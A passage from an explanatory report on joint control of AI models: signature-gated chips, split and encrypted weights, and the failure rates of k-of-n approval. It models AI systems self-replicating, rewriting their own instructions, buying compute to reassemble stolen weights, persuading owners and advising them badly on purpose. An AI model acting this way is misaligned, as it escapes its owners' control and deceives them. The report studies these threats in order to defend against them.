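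Requiring all three bodies to sign has opposite effects in the two kinds of rule. If all three must sign before a change goes ahead, changes are hard to make, and the current system keeps running until they agree. If all three must sign for the machines to keep running, any one of them can stop the machines by not signing. Owners therefore need to decide what happens when nobody signs before they choose a threshold.

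| Rule | Signatures for a new version | Signatures to keep running | Refusals that stop the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-of-five updates without expiry | 3 | None | Refusing cannot stop them |
| Aarne and Petrie's basic design, with three approvers | 3 | 2 each time the current version expires | 2 |
| Buterin's weekly signatures | Not covered | 3 every week | 1 |

The design in the middle row is a compromise. Aarne and Petrie want every approver to sign each new set of rules, which would expire after a fixed period, perhaps three months. If the approvers can't agree on the next set, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one. Without that provision, a single approver could threaten to shut down everybody's chips to win concessions. The threat would be especially serious from an approver that had bypassed the mechanism on its own chips, because it could disable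 its rivals' hardware and keep using its own.

But extensions create a loophole. Suppose all three approvers sign a stricter rule, and two of them then secretly sign an extension of the old one for some of their own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer rule exists. Chips could report which version they are running, but an operator could claim that any missing chips were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

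A chip with expired rules could switch to a fallback mode instead of stopping completely. It could then still do small computations or run models that the owners have already approved as safe. Owners would probably find it easier to refuse a signature if hospitals didn't lose their software as a result. But Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody can force a repair to a security flaw in the fallback mode if it can't be revoked.

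The renewal period also limits how quickly a refusal takes effect. The machines could run for up to seven days after the last approval with weekly signatures, or up to three months with a three-month licence. The unattended chain of copies in the Palisade experiment took less than three hours. Very short periods would create more work for the signers and cause more accidental shutdowns.

Each signature in Buterin's scheme would be valid for every chip, so the bodies could not keep one machine running without keeping them all running. The signatures therefore wouldn't single out a misbehaving system, and he didn't intend them to. He sees the all-or-nothing design as an advantage because it makes it harder to exempt the military. It would also let a model copy itself from one licensed chip to another all week without a new signature. The scheme is meant for emergencies, and he hopes it could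 cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. He calls it a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

### Outside the signature check

A valid signature proves that somebody used the owner's key on exactly this file, but not that the owner opened, tested or understood it. Nobody can tell what a file does from its 32-byte hash. A signature is also valid if someone deceived the owner into giving it. NIST similarly warns that a product can comply with the NIST standard and still be part of an insecure system. If owners had had to approve every new agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine, they might well have signed the later ones without looking.

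The check also works only on chips that have it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the mechanism into new chips would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. On those estimates, the changeover would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work. Adding parts to existing chips could be quicker but somewhat less secure. Even then, Buterin, Petrie and Aarne would all largely exempt consumer hardware. That is reasonable if the worry is the very largest models, but at least one of the models that copied themselves at Fudan can run on a home computer.

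Replication is harder to guard against than forbidden training. Aarne and Petrie point out that a developer would have to tamper with many chips to train a large model against the rules, but might need to tamper with only one to extract a finished model. Among other safeguards, they propose that inspectors test one in every thousand finished devices. This would give inspectors a 63% chance of catching at least one device if 1,000 had been tampered with, but only a 0.1% chance if there were just one. Inspectors would then have to depend on the other safeguards, such as cameras in the factory and seals on the packaging.

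The owners also cannot use signatures to recall a copy that already exists. The weights of any current model were readable files on ordinary machines before anyone could lock them into special chips, and engineers will have made backups and test versions. The developer can promise to delete these, and auditors can search for them, but a missed copy will run on any ordinary machine with enough memory, no matter how many owners refuse to sign.

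## Can a model be divided so that no owner can copy or change it alone?

Signatures control a model only while nobody has a readable copy of its weights. Model splitting, in which each owner holds only some of the weights, is meant to ensure that no such copy ever exists.

*Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind paper, proposed splitting a model between two or more parties so that they could train it jointly and each would have to consent every time it ran or learned. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each with its own weights. In the paper's example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the others. To train the model, Alice puts an input through her layer and sends the resulting numbers (activations) to Bob. Bob puts them through his layers, compares the output with the correct answer and works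 backwards to find how each of his weights should change. He sends Alice the part of the correction that concerns her layer, and she adjusts her weights.

Either owner can stop the training by not replying, and can later stop the finished model from answering. If they start from random weights, neither has ever held the whole model.

### Replacing a missing layer

Bob could get round Alice's refusal by training a replacement for her layer. Martic and colleagues call this the model completion problem, and they assumed a thief who has all the training data and every weight except the missing ones. To measure the difficulty, they trained a model, overwrote one layer with random numbers and retrained the model until it regained its original performance. The hardness of completion is the amount of retraining needed, using the fastest method available, divided by the amount of original training.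 A hardness of 1 means the stolen layers are worthless, because starting from scratch would take no more training.

For two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, full recovery took about 40% of the original training. Recovering a slightly worse model took much less training. After losing its first layer, ResNet50 got 90% of the way back to its best score with 2% of the training it had originally needed to reach that level. The 40% figure therefore applies only if a thief needs a perfect copy.

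The size of the missing piece had little effect on how much training it took to replace. In A3C, an agent that plays Atari games, the first layer has 8,192 weights and a later one has about 1.18 million, or 93% of the total. With the best method tried, replacing the small first layer took 66% of the original training and replacing the large one took 33%, so an owner with less than 1% of this model would have been harder to replace than an owner with nearly all of it. Martic and colleagues suggest that this is because every later layer depends on the output of the first. The effect was much weaker in AlexNet and in another Atari agent, Rainbow, so owners can't assume that the first layer is always the hardest to replace.

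Rainbow keeps a record of its last million moves. A thief who had that record could replace the second layer with 39% of the original training, compared with 70% without it. Owners would therefore need to guard the logs of what a model has done as well as its weights.

All these figures are upper limits on the protection. Martic and colleagues tried four retraining methods and thought that much faster ones probably exist. Bob has also been receiving Alice's activations throughout, so if he knows the inputs too, he can train a substitute layer to reproduce those activations directly. Martic and colleagues did not test this method.

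### Computing on weights that nobody can read

Splitting leaves each owner able to read their own piece. Three other methods promise to hide the weights more thoroughly.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The owners could encrypt the weights, divide the decryption key among themselves by secret sharing and hand the encrypted model to any host. The host's answers would be encrypted, and nobody could read them until enough owners helped to decrypt them, so a stolen copy of the file would be useless without those owners.

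The fastest recent systems do something different, however. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) distinguishes between encrypting the weights and encrypting the user's query. Work on large models has mostly encrypted the query, to keep it private from a cloud company that holds the weights in readable form:

- Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, needed 366 seconds to put a prompt of 128 tokens (fragments of text) through a model with eight billion weights, on one H100 chip. They say explicitly that they do not protect the weights.
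- You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, processed a prompt of the same length in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight, before the model had written anything.
- Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir*, report just under 100 seconds for each token of output. At that speed, an answer of 400 tokens would take about 11 hours.

Encrypting the weights as well would be even slower, because after the first layer the host would have to multiply encrypted weights by encrypted activations. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) notes that multiplying two encrypted values takes substantially more computation than other operations.

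The computing time is falling fast, though. *CryptoTensors* (2025) dismissed the method as impractical because a model with about 100 million weights took several minutes for each pass. You et al. ran BERT-Base, a model of roughly that size, in 24.6 seconds on one A100 chip, compared with a reported 602 seconds for the method they built on. Encryption might soon be practical for a small model that makes a few important decisions, but not for a large one that writes code all day.

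Secure multiparty computation divides every number among the parties, so each holds a share of every weight. If a weight is 7, for example, one party might hold 3 and the other 4. To multiply the weight by a public input of 5, each party multiplies its own share by 5, and the results, 15 and 20, add up to 35. Real systems choose the shares at random from a huge range, so that one share reveals nothing. Multiplying two divided numbers is harder because the parties have to exchange messages, and a large language model does billions of multiplications for every token.

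This method suits owners better than query encryption because existing systems protect the model as well as the prompt, according to Fan and colleagues. Its main drawbacks, according to both Fan and colleagues and Yu and colleagues, are heavy communication and the need for parties who do not collude. The paper on one system, PUMA, cited in *FESC* (2026), is titled "Secure inference of LLaMA-7B in five minutes". The title does not include the amount of text processed in that time, but even a full page every five minutes would be slow for an agent that has to read and reply hundreds of times in one task.

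A trusted execution environment relies on hardware instead of mathematics. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area. The owners first request an attestation from the chip, a signed statement of which program is running in that area. If they have approved that program, they send their shares of the key, and the machine's operator never sees the weights. The chip then does ordinary arithmetic on the decrypted weights, which avoids the slowdown of the cryptographic methods.

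In return, the owners have to trust the chip's physical protection and its manufacturer, whose secret key every attestation depends on. As with the guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues proposed, one successful attack on the chip could bypass all the owners at once.

Plain splitting looks attractive by comparison. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) reports that Petals, a volunteer network that spreads a model's layers over many machines, has run a 70-billion-weight model at six tokens a second.

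| Method | Who can read the weights | What the owners have to trust | Cost for a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption of the weights | Nobody without the key | Key holders do not collude | More than the 100 seconds per token reported with readable weights |
| Multiparty computation | No single party | Parties do not collude | Constant communication between the parties |
| Trusted execution environment | The chip, but not its operator | The manufacturer and the chip's physical protection | Near ordinary speed, on special chips |
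| Plain splitting | Each owner reads one piece | Owners do not collude, and a missing piece is costly to retrain | Six tokens a second in Petals |

### Pieces that stop fitting together

Petals has no defence against a host that collects the pieces one at a time. In a network that anyone can join, a host can copy its piece, leave, and return under a new name to receive a different piece, repeating this until it has the whole model. Long and colleagues, at the company Pluralis Research, try to prevent this by changing the pieces faster than anyone can collect them.

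In their design, the network divides the model into stages, which are blocks of consecutive layers, and assigns machines to stages at random. Several machines hold replicas of each stage, so no part of the model is lost when one drops out. Each machine exchanges activations only with machines holding the neighbouring stages. The training code and data can be public, but no machine ever holds all the weights.

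A model with two stages and one weight in each can illustrate the method. The first stage multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies the result by 10, so the model multiplies by 60. The first host then doubles its weight to 12 and the second halves its weight to 5. The model still multiplies by 60, but the number passed between the stages is twice as large. Later, the hosts repeat this with a factor of five, which makes the weights 60 and 1. A thief who copied the first weight when it was 12 and the second when it was 1 has a model that multiplies by 12 instead of 60. To repair it, the thief needs the factor of five that the hosts used between the two thefts.

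In a real model the factor is a random matrix, which Long and colleagues call a transform. The hosts on either side of a boundary do the following at regular intervals:

1. The host of the earlier stage generates a random transform and its inverse, which undoes it.
2. It sends them to the host of the next stage.
3. The earlier host multiplies its outgoing weights by the transform, and the later host multiplies its incoming weights by the inverse.
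4. Both hosts delete the transform and its inverse.

For Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, each transform is a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix of about four million numbers. Long and colleagues mostly use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the activations without stretching them. Matrices that stretch some directions more than others would make rounding errors grow exponentially as the transforms accumulate.

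To join two pieces taken at different times, a thief needs the product of all the transforms in between, called the bridge matrix. Each host sees the latest transform at its own boundaries, so it can join pieces taken one step apart. The network therefore makes new machines wait two steps before they receive a stage.

The disguise adds little overhead. When running the Llama model with a new transform every 30 seconds, Long and colleagues measured 3% more delay, 0.1% more network traffic and 10% more memory. After 10,000 transforms, or about three and a half days at that rate, prediction quality had hardly changed for Llama or the half-billion-weight Qwen 2.5, provided each host kept a high-precision copy of its own piece. During training, a transform every 100 steps added 1.6% to the time, and the final error of three sizes of GPT-2 stayed within 0.01 of ordinary training.

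These were all simulations on a single machine. Pluralis researchers have used a related system to train a 7.5-billion-weight model publicly across the internet, but Long and colleagues do not report using the transforms in that run.

They also tested what a thief could do with a complete set of mismatched pieces. They measured this by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The intact Llama model has a perplexity of about 19, while the mismatched one started above 60,000, no better than random weights. Retraining it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train a model from scratch to that level, and reaching 17 took at least 80%.

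Long and colleagues retrained the whole mismatched model. A thief might do better by keeping the stolen weights fixed and training only the missing bridge matrices, which contain far fewer numbers. It is hard to guess whether this would work. When Martic and colleagues froze the intact layers of their image classifiers and trained only the missing one, full recovery took as much training as starting again.

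A thief could also calculate a bridge matrix without any retraining. If the same input passes a boundary at two times, the two sets of activations differ only by the bridge, and a thief with enough of these pairs can solve for it with ordinary algebra. Inputs normally differ each time, but a thief who controls an earlier stage on both occasions could send the same false activations twice. Long and colleagues propose catching this by comparing a machine's activations with those from other replicas and from earlier steps. They argue that the check is easy but did not test it against a live attacker.

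### How many machines would a thief need?

Suppose a model has eight stages with four replicas each, and a thief controls 1% of the machines in the network. The network reassigns machines at random every 30 seconds, which counts as one step.

Without transforms, the thief only has to hold each stage once. By Long and colleagues' exact formula, the chance of this passes 50% at 62 steps, so the thief will probably have the whole model within about half an hour. They also approximate the chance as (pRT)^S, where p is the thief's share of the machines, R the number of replicas, T the number of steps and S the number of stages. This approximation reaches 1 when T is 1/(pR), which is 25 steps or about 12 minutes, but it is too high at that point, where the exact formula gives only 2.6%.

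With transforms, the thief has to hold all eight stages within three consecutive steps, because pieces from the first and third steps can both be converted to match the middle one. Each stage has four places, so the network fills 12 places per stage over three steps. The chance that the thief misses all 12 is 0.99^12, or 88.6%, so the chance of holding that stage at least once is 11.4%. Raising that chance to the eighth power gives the chance of holding all eight stages, about 2.8 in 100 million.

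A million steps take 347 days and give the thief nearly a million such chances. The paper's approximation, (T − 2)(3pR)^S, gives the thief an overall chance of 4%, while the exact formula gives 2.7%. That chance rises quickly if the thief has more machines. The table uses the exact formulas.

| Thief's share of machines | Time to a 50% chance without transforms | Chance after a million steps with transforms | Time to a 50% chance with transforms |
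|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31 minutes | 2.7% | 24 years |
| 2% | 15 minutes | 99% | 52 days |
| 3% | 10 minutes | Almost 100% | 3 days |
| 5% | 6 minutes | Almost 100% | 3 hours |

Doubling the thief's share of the machines from 1% to 2% makes success in any three-step window about 166 times likelier, because the thief needs eight stages at once. In a network of 1,000 machines, that means renting twenty machines instead of ten. Someone determined to get the weights could afford that. An AI system with its own money could too, and it could join the network because a newcomer only has to prove that it has a suitable machine.

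Extra replicas weaken the protection in the same way. With eight replicas of each stage instead of four, a thief with 1% of the machines again has a 99% chance of succeeding after a million steps. Dividing the model into more stages makes the protection much stronger, because the thief must hold more stages together.

The 24-year figure also depends on the model having skip connections, as modern language models do. These are shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, and they tie each stage to the transforms at both of its boundaries. In a network without them, the thief only has to match neighbouring stages two at a time. At a 1% share, the thief then reaches a 50% chance in about an hour and a half, which is not much better than having no transforms.

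Some of the assumptions favour the thief. The formulas assume that machines move at every step, whereas Long and colleagues would let them keep the same stage and would give preference to those that had waited longest. But keeping machines in place creates another risk. The formulas also assume that hosts delete each transform, which a dishonest host could record instead. A thief who held every second stage for a long time could record the transforms at every boundary, then collect the remaining stages one at a time and convert them.

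### Colluding hosts, imitation and the scaffold

Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest and that no coalition controls more than a small share of the machines. In the example above, which has 32 places, eight hosts each holding a different stage could assemble the model immediately. Eight hosts chosen at random would have only a 0.6% chance of covering all the stages, but hosts who can find out which stages others hold could choose their partners deliberately. Machines are not told which stage they have, but a host can compare its piece with the model's published design to find out.

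In a fixed group, such as eight named universities that each hold one stage of the model, nobody can leave and return under a false name. Transforms would still help against a thief who steals the stages one by one over time, much as refreshing the shares of a secret does. They would not stop the universities from pooling their stages, or an AI system from persuading them to do so.

Hosts in the open network also lack the power of refusal that Alice and Bob had. If a host objects to a round of training and withdraws, the other replicas carry on and a waiting machine takes its place. To stop the training, all the hosts of one stage would have to withdraw together, with nobody willing to replace them. The design prevents a small group from taking the model away, but it gives no individual a say over how the model changes, and it makes the model hard to halt.

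Somebody who cannot get a model's weights can still train another model on its answers. Long and colleagues exclude such imitation from their study, although they cite several successful cases, including one in which researchers recovered a layer of a commercial language model through a limited number of ordinary queries. People can copy some of any useful model's abilities this way, however carefully its owners divide the weights. Owners can limit the number of queries and watch for suspicious patterns, but an AI system that produces thousands of answers a day as part of its job may supply enough training data without any unusual activity.

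Splitting the weights also does not protect the scaffold, so an agent could still rewrite its standing instructions, as the OpenClaw agents did. Each host of a divided model receives only long lists of numbers from its neighbours, so it would not notice the rewrite, nor could it tell whether the model was answering a customer or writing the training code for its successor. To control changes to the scaffold, the owners would also need something like a signature check on it.

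The purpose of the Pluralis design explains some of these gaps. Its authors all work for the company, and they want the people who supply computing power to earn money by selling access to the model. That plan fails if a participant can keep a free copy, so they measure security by the cost of making a copy relative to the cost of training. They think that even a copy costing a tenth of the original training would probably be too expensive for most attackers. This standard is sensible for a business but too weak for owners who want to prevent any unapproved copy, because a government or a rich company could pay the full price.

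Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can inspect the weights of such a model, which rules out some safety evaluations and could help people who want to run harmful services. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour and publish the results. Owners who had to approve a retrained version could test its answers, but they could not examine the weights for anything the tests missed.

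## How do the number of owners and the threshold change the risk?

Signature checks and split weights both require k of n owners to agree. With plain splitting, k equals n, because the model needs every piece. Such a rule can fail because enough owners approve something they should have refused (a wrongful approval) or because too few approve something they should have allowed (a missed approval). Both risks are easy to calculate if owners err independently, but often they don't.

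### Wrongful approvals

Suppose each of n owners approves a bad request with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that exactly i of them approve is C(n, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(n − i), where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i owners out of n. The request passes if k or more owners approve it, so the chance of a wrongful approval is the sum of these terms from i = k to i = n.

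With five owners, a threshold of three and q = 0.05, the chance that three particular owners approve a bad request and the other two refuse is 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.000113. There are ten ways to choose the three, which gives 0.00113, and the cases where four or five approve add 0.00003. The total is 0.12%, or about one bad request in 860, compared with one in 20 for a single owner.

When each owner has a separate copy, one yes is enough. If each of five owners independently has a 5% chance of saying yes, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. With 100 owners, it is 99%.

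A higher threshold only delays this problem if it stays fixed while the group grows. If the threshold stays at three, going from five owners to nine raises the chance of a wrongful approval from 0.12% to 0.84%, and with 100 owners the chance is 88%. Owners who admit new members therefore need to raise the threshold too.

### Missed approvals

Let r be the probability that an owner approves a good request in time. The group fails to approve the request in time if fewer than k owners do, which has a probability equal to the sum of C(n, i) × r^i × (1 − r)^(n − i) from i = 0 to i = k − 1. The table uses q = 0.05 and r = 0.9.

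| Rule | Bad request approved | Good request approved in time |
|---|---|---|
| One-of-five (separate copies) | 23% | 99.999% |
| Two-of-five | 2.3% | 99.95% |
| Three-of-five | 0.12% | 99% |
| Four-of-five | 0.003% | 92% |
| Five-of-five | 0.00003% | 59% |

Requiring four signatures instead of three prevents about one wrongful approval per 1,000 bad requests, but it adds 73 missed approvals per 1,000 good ones. If good and bad requests are equally common, the fourth signature is worthwhile only if a wrongful approval does at least 65 times as much harm as a missed one. That seems plausible for a copy that nobody can recall. Adding a fifth signature is worthwhile only if a wrongful approval does about 11,000 times as much harm as a missed one.

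Professional cryptographers have made this mistake. For its 2025 election, the International Association for Cryptologic Research divided the decryption key among three trustees and required all three to take part, so that no two could collude. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* recounts that one trustee lost his part and the association had to annul the election. For the rerun, it required only two of the three. With the probabilities used here, that change would raise the chance of a timely approval from 73% to 97%, and the chance of a wrongful one from 0.01% to 0.7%.

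### When one event affects several owners

The figures so far assume that the owners make mistakes independently. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that a shared fault, such as a flaw in signing software that all five owners use, makes them all approve a bad request. The three-of-five rule then fails with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116, or about 1.1%, which is nearly ten times as often as before.

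Raising the threshold hardly helps. Even a five-of-five rule fails 1.0% of the time, and it approves only 59% of good requests in time. Limiting how many owners one event can affect helps more. If the software flaw affected only two of the five, the three-of-five rule would fail only if another owner also made a mistake, and the total risk would be 0.26%. Five owners with a threshold of three can get this protection if no three of them use the same software. The 1% is only an illustration, and a real group would find it hard to estimate.

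### When a system asks again

A system can also keep making requests. If it makes 1,000 bad ones and the owners judge each one separately, the chance that at least one passes a three-of-five rule is 1 − (1 − 0.00116)^1000, or 69%. The chance reaches 50% after about 600 requests. Under a four-of-five rule, the chance after 1,000 requests is 3%.

The formula's important assumption is that the owners judge each request afresh. If they recognise an identical request and refuse it again, the repeat adds no risk. But a system that rewords its request after each refusal could learn which arguments work and win approval more often than the formula predicts. Owners can limit the number of requests, though a strict limit would also delay some good ones. With at most 50 bad requests a year, the three-of-five rule has a 6% chance of letting one through.

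Repeated requests increase the risk from some common-cause failures but not others. If the 1% event can happen anew with each request, the system has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 62 requests. If the 1% is the chance that the software has a permanent flaw, repeated requests don't make the flaw more likely to exist.

### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) study groups in which any one member can act alone. In their model, N agents each consider an initiative whose true value, V*, may be positive or negative. They all want to act only if V* is positive, but each sees only an estimate, which is V* plus an independent random error that is equally likely to be positive or negative. If V* is negative, an agent acts by mistake when its error pushes the estimate above zero.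 If each agent has probability p of making this mistake, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for separate copies.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V* is −1. One agent acting alone would make the mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent makes it is about 50% with four agents, 58% with five and 97% with twenty. The group acts too often because its most optimistic member decides, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased.

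One of their historical examples is fairly close to replication. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, but it took only one. Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a couple of dozen in 1859, expecting little harm, and they multiplied and became the country's most hated pest.

In the model, q also depends on the request. A q of 0.05 corresponds to a clearly bad request, with a V* of about −1.6. If V* is −0.5, each owner approves 31% of the time, and the request passes even the three-of-five rule 17% of the time. A system that can't get a clearly bad change approved might achieve the same result through a series of slightly bad ones.

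The unilateralist's curse also applies in reverse when any one member can block an initiative. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A five-of-five rule gives every owner a veto, so the most pessimistic owner can block a proposal that the other four support.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents should act or block alone less often, by just enough to remove the group's bias. One of three ways they suggest to follow it is for agents to share their evidence, although this takes time and people may still disagree. Another is for agents to correct their own estimates by asking what the initiative would be worth if everyone else thought it a bad idea. With four agents, under Bostrom and colleagues' assumptions, each should then act only if its estimate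 is above 1 instead of above zero. This reduces the chance that somebody acts from about 50% to 9% when V* is −1, and somebody still acts 94% of the time when V* is +1.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse does not apply to all agents. But agents can correct for the curse only if they know roughly how many others could act, and nobody knows that once a model has open weights.

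The remaining remedy is to let the group decide, for example by majority vote. In Bostrom and colleagues' five-agent calculations, majority voting did nearly as well as knowing the true value. But their agents follow the vote voluntarily, and owners with separate copies might not.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that mavericks began much of what people now regard as progress, despite their contemporaries' disapproval. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. The objection seems weaker for replication, because owners can later approve a copy they wrongly refused but may never be able to recall one they wrongly approved.

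### Condorcet's jury theorem

When a majority decides, adding people makes the right decision more likely if the voters are competent and independent. This means that each voter is right more than half the time, all are right equally often, and one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that, under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of five is right 68% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

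If each voter is right only 40% of the time, then by the same arithmetic a majority is less likely to be right as the group grows. An AI system that can persuade each owner to approve a bad request with probability 0.6 will get past a single owner 60% of the time, a three-of-five rule 68% of the time, and a 51-of-101 rule about 98% of the time. Majority rule in a larger group is therefore worse than a single owner against such a system. Requiring all five of five owners to approve would lower its chance of success to 8%.

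Adding less competent members can also make a good group worse. Suppose the five owners admit two more, who each approve bad requests half the time, and raise the threshold to four of seven signatures. The chance of a wrongful approval still rises from 0.12% to 0.62%.

Secret ballots stop voters from copying each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that shared evidence can still make their votes agree, so the votes may not be independent. If all the owners read the same misleading test report, each is likely to make the same mistake. In a more realistic version of the theorem, larger groups still do better, but adding members no longer brings the group close to certainty, because its reliability is limited by the evidence its members share.

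The theorem concerns majority votes, but a majority is not always the best threshold. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, note that simple majority rule is optimal when voters are equally competent and the two options are symmetric. If refusing a copy is easy to reverse but approving one is not, the options are not symmetric, which is an argument for a higher threshold for approval.

### Five owners with one adviser

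Few owners could assess a new version of a model without help, so they might well ask an AI system for advice. If they all ask the same one, they share a source of error, even if they never speak to each other.

In a standard model of this, each voter copies an "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise ignores the leader. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that if the leader is right as often as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². The table applies his formulas to owners, with an adviser as the leader, and assumes that each of them errs on 5% of bad requests.

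| Chance that an owner copies the adviser | Correlation between two votes | Wrongful approval, 3-of-5 | Wrongful approval, 51-of-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.12% | Almost 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.52% | Almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 4.7% | 5.0% |

Each owner alone is wrong 5% of the time in every row, so testing the owners one by one wouldn't reveal that their errors are correlated. With a copying probability of 0.2, the correlation is barely noticeable, but the three-of-five rule fails more than four times as often as it would if the errors were independent. At 0.8, the group is hardly safer than one owner.

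Dietrich and Spiekermann show that adding owners doesn't guarantee a correct decision if the owners follow a shared adviser too often. If each owner follows the adviser with probability π and is otherwise right with probability p, the majority in a very large group is reliable only if π is below 1 − 1/(2p). For owners who are right 95% of the time, the limit is 47%. Above it, a mistaken adviser leads most of the group to the wrong decision, however many owners there are.

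People may exceed that limit. Shaw and Nave (*Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an optional AI assistant that was sometimes made to give wrong answers. In the first experiment, people who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time, Shaw told PsyPost (*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*). That figure overstates how often people copied the assistant, because some would have given the same wrong answer unaided. Owners deciding whether to release a model might also take more care. There is also some evidence that people resist AI advice. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found no detectable influence of language models on experienced forecasters' predictions, though his test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated.

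An adviser might also give bad advice on purpose. If it is a copy of the system making the request, it could recommend exactly the changes that the owners should refuse. If each owner copies its recommendation with probability 0.8, 95% of those changes would pass the three-of-five rule.

Using a different company's model for each owner gives less protection than they might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies.

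Later tests suggest the problem persists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one to trust.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how much independent information such a panel provides. For n voters with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of votes is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes. A hundred models with the same correlation would have only 2.5. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one item in the whole test.

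A unanimous vote is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a panel looks the same from outside whether its members are all correct or all wrong. They suggest comparing how often the members disagree with how often independent members would. In the running example, independent owners would split on 23% of bad requests, so the chance of 20 unanimous decisions in a row on such requests would be only 0.6%. After such a run, the requests might have been easy, but the owners would have reason to check whether they were all relying on the same source.

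Owners can keep some independence by recording their own verdicts before they see the adviser's. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes one such procedure. A person and a machine choose separately, their choice stands if they agree, and a majority vote settles any disagreement. The procedure doesn't help if both have read the same misleading report.

### When it helps to add owners

If owners are independent and equally careful, enlarging the group can reduce both wrong approvals of bad requests and failures to approve good ones in time. Raising the threshold alone cannot reduce both. A five-of-nine rule wrongly approves 0.003% of bad requests, compared with 0.12% for three-of-five, and approves 99.9% of good ones in time, compared with 99.1%. The owners can also lose four keys instead of two and still approve requests, and a thief has to steal five keys instead of three.

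But extra owners do little to prevent a failure they all share. If the chance of a common-cause failure is 1%, the four new owners reduce the total risk of a wrongful approval only from 1.1% to 1.0%. If the original five could instead cut that chance to 0.1%, for example by using different signing software and separate tests, their total risk would fall to 0.2%.

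## How can the people who approve be absent, deceived, bought or persuaded?

The 5% error rate in these examples combines very different failures. An owner may be away, misread a request, take a bribe or give in to a persuasive argument. Groups that guard cryptocurrency have faced most of these problems. Their records are unusually useful because votes and signatures on a blockchain are public and thieves have a strong motive to attack these groups.

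### Owners who don't turn up

Most people with a vote in a DAO don't use it. *New Online Communities* (2023) cites a study of five DAOs in which turnout was 1.77%. If the holders of that share of the tokens vote, one person with 0.9% of all tokens can outvote the rest.

A few large holders cast most of the votes. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) found that fewer than ten participants controlled a majority of the voting power in 17 of 21 systems. In the four financial DAOs that *Blockchain Governance* (2024) examined, the three largest voters could often settle a proposal if they agreed. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) reports an analysis of 872 DAOs in which insiders, such as founders and developers, had enough votes, on average, to decide alone in 7.54% of them.

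Workload may be part of the reason approvers are absent. *Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance* (Tchuente, 2026) covers 136 DAOs from 2020 to 2022. In the median quarter, a DAO voted on seven proposals and its three largest voters held 89% of the voting power used. Up to about nine proposals a quarter, a 10% increase in proposals came with roughly 11% more active voters. Beyond that, the same increase came with only 6% more.

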